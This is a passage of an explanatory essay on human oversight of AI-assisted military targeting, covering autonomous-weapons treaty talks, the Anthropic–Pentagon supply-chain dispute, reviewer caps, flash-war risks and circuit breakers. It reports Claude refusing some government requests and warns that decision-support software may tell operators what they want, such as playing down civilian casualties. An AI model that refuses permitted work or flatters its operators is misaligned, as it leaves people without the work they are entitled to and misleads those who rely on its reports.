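Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and ban blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further approval once a person has activated them. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Governments disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and whether to make them binding.

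Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement but not on its legal status. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Шподарева, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. Ukraine, which is developing its own autonomous drones, was among the countries willing to accept a protocol.

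The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, though the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

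Those 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No country could veto it. But the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also lack some of the countries most likely to use them.

A binding treaty along these lines would also not cover the warehouse strike, because a person approved the target. It could make the problem slightly worse if armies kept a hurried human approval step mainly to show that their weapons were not autonomous.

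### Whether a supplier can set limits

If governments won't agree on limits, suppliers might impose their own. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes and had made a policy of demanding this from AI vendors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

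After the negotiations failed, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026. Contractors had to certify that they weren't using its models in military work. The label is more often associated with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

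Anthropic argues that current AI models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. A maker knows its product's weaknesses better than most customers do. If it expects a use to kill the wrong people, refusing to sell the product for that use is a more effective precaution than a warning in the manual.

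The Pentagon argues for another kind of reliability, in which commanders know that software will perform a lawful task when they ask for it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that takes no side on the ethics, notes that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. There is also a democratic objection, which is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service.

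The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis to believe that Anthropic would do this. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

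On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

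Under the Washington ruling, a supplier can still refuse a military use, but the Pentagon can then shut it out of defence work, including work for other contractors. A company that depends on military sales could hardly afford to lose that work, and the Pentagon can look for a supplier that sets no conditions. The demand for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, since the law places few explicit limits on AI in targeting.

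Anthropic's two conditions would not have prevented the warehouse strike either. American forces used Claude within Maven during the Iran war, but people approved the targets, and the company objected to weapons that need no such approval. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges delayed when their decision would take effect.

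## Slowing down, reviewing better or deciding in advance

In the warehouse case, the colonel could have given the captain more time to look at her target by extending the deadline. Neither a treaty nor Anthropic's conditions would have given her that time. An army that wants to keep its pace can change how people review targets, or have people set limits beforehand and let machines act within them.

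### Caps and compulsory pauses

A cap limits how many targets one reviewer may handle. To allow half an hour for each, the software would stop offering targets after the twenty-fourth in a 12-hour shift. A compulsory pause delays each approval, for example by locking the approval button for ten minutes after the reviewer opens the file. Both measures would reduce the number of strikes, because some targets, such as trucks, would move before they could be hit. Buildings could still be hit later, but a force hoping to paralyse its enemy on the first day would lose some of the surprise.

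There is some evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to follow a machine's bad advice. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, describes research at the University of Pennsylvania in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would go along with a faulty AI assistant. Tripling the odds would raise a 50% chance of following the bad advice to 75%. The pathologists described earlier did not reverse correct answers more often when hurried, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

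Imposing a pause also differs from removing a tight deadline, because a reviewer can wait out a locked button while thinking about something else. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested something closer to a pause in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to swap ingredients in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were simply shown the advice with an explanation, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Officers with a queue to clear would probably like them even less.

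A headquarters could also meet a cap by adding reviewers who can't do the job. The Cipher Brief gives an example from outside AI. To comply with Pentagon restrictions on foreigners' access to sensitive systems, Microsoft hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter changes that engineers in China had written. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

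### How a flash war would start

Slowing one's own reviewers does not slow an opponent's machines. Some worry about a "flash war", in which two automated forces react to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a large one before anyone intervenes. White (2026), the deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College, imagines a sensor glitch that leads one side's software to predict an attack and act first, which sets off the other side's software.

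If each side answers within two seconds and every reply is 50% larger than the last, the twentieth reply comes within 40 seconds and is about 3,300 times (1.5²⁰) the size of the original incident. If each reply is instead 10% smaller than the last, the twentieth is only about an eighth of the original. A person has equally little time to step in in both cases, but only needs to when the replies grow. White therefore wants automated systems to default to defensive or standby postures when uncertain.

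The danger of a flash war is hypothetical, and physical forces would soon reach their limits because drones take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of missiles. Rodriguez interviewed Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and notes in her summary that logistics slow physical warfare while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A flash war is therefore most plausible between computer networks, or between forces that already face each other at close range.

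Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell a soldier to defend himself but not start a war, and trust him to work out what that means. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greece, one firm sold about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. Automated traders reacted to the falling price and to one another. The Dow Jones index lost more than 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within about 20 minutes.

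The E-Mini trades on an exchange run by CME, a Chicago company. A fall in its price can trigger stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, explained that when the exchange's computers detect a possible cascade of these sales in the E-Mini, they halt trading for five seconds so that new orders can arrive. They did this at 2:45:28 p.m. According to the official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), as quoted in Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. Duffy (2010), speaking for CME in the Senate, said that the price then rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 in three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

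CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but regulators' advisers also thought it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The advisers warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Prices might have recovered without the pause, and we can't tell from a single crash whether they would have.

Courthouse News reported that the market-wide circuit breakers, adopted in 1988, did not trip that day. The Dow fell about 9% at its worst, just short of the lowest threshold at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, then approved tighter circuit breakers. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2011) and a later *Investor Bulletin* describe them.

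| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide breakers in force in May 2010 | A fall of at least 10% from the previous day's close | Trading stops across the market |
| Single-stock pause, June 2010 | A share price moves 10% or more within five minutes | Trading in that share stops on every exchange |
| Limit Up-Limit Down, approved in 2012 | A large, sudden move in one share's price | Exchanges refuse trades outside a price band |
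| Revised market-wide breakers, approved in 2012 | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20% |

Circuit breakers can also spread market disruption. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of many shares in New York. Investors could not tell what funds holding those shares were worth, the funds' prices plunged, and the plunge triggered 1,278 more halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Investigators of the 2010 crash had asked whether slowing one exchange while others traded normally had worsened the crash, Compliance Week reported.

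### Why enemies have no exchange

An exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same instant because all their orders pass through its computers. Opponents in war share no such system and have no referee they both obey. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout, and that he doesn't know how anyone would put a speed limit on warfare. A pause also does less in war. Low prices brought buyers back to the market within five seconds, but no similar incentive draws in anyone to calm two armies, and missiles already in flight keep going.

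Each side can still install circuit breakers on its own weapons, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests. Software might, for example, require human approval after ten automatic shots in a minute. But an enemy who learned of the limit could send ten cheap decoys ahead of the real missiles. A safer design would keep intercepting missiles automatically but require a person to approve any strike on the launchers. This gives up little protection in the first minute and interrupts the exchange when a reply would be most likely to escalate it.

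Agreements between states could supply some of what the exchange provides. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other by aiming guns or missile launchers, and each captain could see whether the other complied. A limit on automation is harder to check, because a captain can't see whether another ship's software waits for human approval, and an engineer could change the setting overnight. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, argues that Western limits on automation make strategic sense only alongside commitments that each side can verify. That is a good argument about contests with an equally fast opponent, but it applies much less to an army bombing fixed buildings, which can choose its own pace whatever software the opponent uses.

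### Looking before the label appears

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first mainly has to decide whether it looks acceptable. If the software hides the label, the reviewer has to study the imagery and write down what stands at the coordinates. Someone who did this with a recent picture of the Minab site would have had a fair chance of noticing the playground. All the West Point cadets also answered before they saw advice, so their results don't show how much the order helped.

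Independent review gives back much of the time the software saved, so a headquarters might apply it to a random sample. Fifty targets at half an hour each take 25 hours, or about two reviewers' shifts. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong target is

1 − (1 − error rate)⁵⁰.

If one target in ten is wrong, as officers reported of Lavender's list, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one error. If one in a thousand is wrong, the chance is about 5%. Checking a sample can therefore quickly expose a bad list, but it would probably miss a single school wrongly listed as a target. White proposes "randomized cognitive audits", in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan, but doesn't report a trial of them. These audits are also good at detecting frequent errors and poor at detecting rare ones.

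### Planting errors on purpose

Airports insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Similarly, people in the gauge experiments watched an unpredictable computer more carefully than a steady one.

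Planted errors also measure how well reviewers work. Suppose they catch 60 of 100 planted mistakes and reject 12 genuine ones. If genuine mistakes are as easy to spot, then

genuine mistakes on the list = 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20,

and the reviewers have approved eight of them. The estimate needs many tests. A reviewer who catches six of only ten might really catch anything from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. It is also too optimistic if the planted mistakes are cruder than the real ones.

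The method carries a risk in targeting that it doesn't carry in airports, where a screener who misses a false gun delays nobody. An officer who approves a false target has ordered an attack on a real place, so the software must remove every test before the list reaches a pilot. If it failed to do so, the result could be worse than the inattention the tests were meant to correct.

### Rotation and practice by hand

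Since attention declines most in the first half-hour of a watch, supervisors could rotate every 20 or 30 minutes. Rotation suits watching a quiet radar screen better than reviewing target files, because an analyst who has followed a building for an hour knows things that a handover note leaves out. It also doesn't help a reviewer who has too many cases.

Rotating people into manual work might help more. In a 1996 experiment with a similar flight simulator, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants handle the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session. After the computer took over again, they caught more of its failures than people who had supervised it throughout.

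Practice has to cover the right skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising an instrument failure. Intelligence officers would similarly need to practise building target files from raw reports and arguing about ambiguous ones, not just learn which buttons to press when the software is off. If reviewers spent a tenth of their time on this practice, a headquarters that needed 42 reviewers would need 47.

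### A program to check the program

The most ambitious proposal is in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026). Summers writes that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. He wants AI to help with both questions by acting as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Palantir's new check in Maven is a narrower version of the idea.

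Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a second program flags 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones. People can then study the 125 flagged targets closely, which takes about 63 hours at half an hour each, instead of 500 hours for the whole list. But reviewers who trust the second program will look less closely than before at the 875 unflagged targets, 20 of which are wrong.

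The gain also depends on the two programs failing for different reasons. A checker that uses the same outdated database will miss the mistakes that database causes. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software may also produce the answers operators want, for example by playing down civilian casualties. A checker could have the same fault. Planted errors would help here too, by showing what both people and the checker miss.

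In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) accept that a machine that never tires is sometimes the right overseer, but they argue that people notice things no rule told them to look for, such as an enemy soldier who is bathing. Their philosophical argument doesn't settle whether software can learn to notice such things, which is an empirical question. In the meantime, a checker that shows its reasons and evidence lets a person judge its verdict, rather than having to trust a green light from one more system.

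### Setting the limits beforehand

The Cipher Brief argues that a formal approval step slows the system without making it safer if nobody can review each action properly. In that case, an army should either narrow the machine's task until people can review each action or admit that the machine decides and control it in other ways.

One option is to decide in advance when weapons may fire by themselves. A commander protecting a harbour might let interceptors do so within 10 km, between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., at objects that fly like missiles and that the software identifies with at least 95% confidence. Lawyers and pilots can examine and argue over those limits before they are needed, and everyone knows who set them. Scharre told CFR that at least 30 countries already have defensive systems with automatic modes, which they normally keep for wartime.

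Wood and Rebera add that judgement is a limited resource. A commander who personally approves every shot at a drone may be exhausted by the time she has to decide whether to attack across a border. Delegating the drone decisions saves her attention for the harder choice. They still advise her to avoid opaque systems unless the alternatives are worse.

The right confidence threshold depends on what each mistake would cost:

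threshold = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly waiting).

If a mistaken shot would kill 290 people in an airliner and a mistaken delay would kill 30 sailors, a commander who counts the lives equally should be at least 91% sure that the object is a missile before firing (290 ÷ 320). If a mistaken shot could also start a war, the threshold should be higher still. White gives similar advice, calling for near-certainty in a tense crisis and a lower threshold in fast defensive fighting. But a score of 95% is useful only if about 95 in 100 objects with that score are missiles in the conditions where the weapon is operating.

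### The strongest case, in cyber defence

This approach suits computer networks better than battlefields. The Cipher Brief describes tools that find a flaw, write a repair and then wait for a person to approve it. The Zero Day Clock, which tracks how soon attackers use newly disclosed flaws, projects that the average time will fall below an hour in 2026 and below a minute by 2028. The 2028 figure is an extrapolation, but even if attackers need an hour, an approval that takes eight hours gives them seven in which to use a flaw that the defenders know how to fix.

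Mistakes also do less harm. The defenders own the machines, can test repairs on copies and can usually reverse a bad decision. Suppose cutting a healthy laptop off the network wastes one hour of work, while leaving an infected one connected causes 99 hours of repairs. By the same formula, software should disconnect any laptop with more than a 1% chance of infection.

An automatic repair can still be expensive to reverse. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights. Sensible limits would therefore make software repair a few machines first and stop if those machines fail. The argument for automatic repair doesn't extend to automatic counterattacks. Intruders often work through other people's computers, so a program that counterattacked could damage a hospital or start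 the kind of exchange that people fear in a flash war.

### When conditions change

Limits are based on conditions at the time they are written. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles did not allow for a British jet coming in to land, and Lavender flagged people who moved house as suspicious, even though an evacuation order could be the reason they moved.

Suppose a commander confirms that no civilians use a stretch of road and then opens it to automatic attack, and each hour there is a 2% chance that civilians start using it. The chance that they have started is about 4% after two hours and 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴) after a day. Short time limits therefore reduce this risk considerably, but someone has to check the road again for each renewal.

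Enemies change conditions deliberately. White warns that an opponent can feed false signals to a system to trigger its preset response, and IAPS notes that software trained on existing doctrine may do badly against irregular tactics. A limit also has to hold when the machine malfunctions. Hehir reports that in a US Navy test a drone was out of human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize.

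A commander can order the machine to stop when the situation changes, but someone or something has to notice the change. A person watching a quiet screen may stop paying attention, and software can recognise only the changes that somebody thought to describe. Limits set in advance work best where little can change unnoticed, such as a patch of open sea for ten minutes, and worst in a town over several days.

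### Eighty-six seconds

Summers claims that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight while using AI to target at machine speed, and must redesign it. His main figure comes from the first day of the Iran war, when a thousand strikes in 24 hours left about 86 seconds for each decision.

That is the average interval between strikes, not the time available for each review. If several people review different targets at once,

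time per target = reviewers at work × 86 seconds.

A thousand strikes a day does not by itself make proper review impossible. With 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could get half an hour of review, and 42 people could cover the day in two shifts. Central Command also chose its first targets over several days, before the missiles were launched.

Higher strike rates would make this kind of review harder to sustain. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the US Air Force wants AI to let it hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 500 reviewers at a time, or 1,000 in two shifts. That is fewer people than the targeting cell had in 2003, but at that pace all 13,000 targets from the war's first 38 days would be hit in 13 hours. Such a rate makes sense in short bursts, or against targets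 that keep moving, where adding reviewers wouldn't allow more time for each decision.

Summers is more persuasive about decisions that a headquarters can't divide among reviewers. He imagines an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks and about to leave for an unknown place. Few people would know about the talks, and none of them could examine a thousand strikes a day. But they could put certain people and places on a restricted list beforehand, so that only those cases reached them. This redesign would require little new technology.

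Another reason to redesign oversight, which has little to do with speed, is to help armies learn from their mistakes. After an American strike in Kabul killed civilians by mistake in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Summers warns that an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow would prevent armies from learning this way. Minab shows that the existing process could fail even when the target was a fixed building.

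His remedy also requires governments to trust the technology more than they are comfortable with, and that trust needs evidence. A headquarters could gather some in peacetime by hiding records as old as Minab's in a training list and comparing how many its reviewers catch with and without the red-team software.
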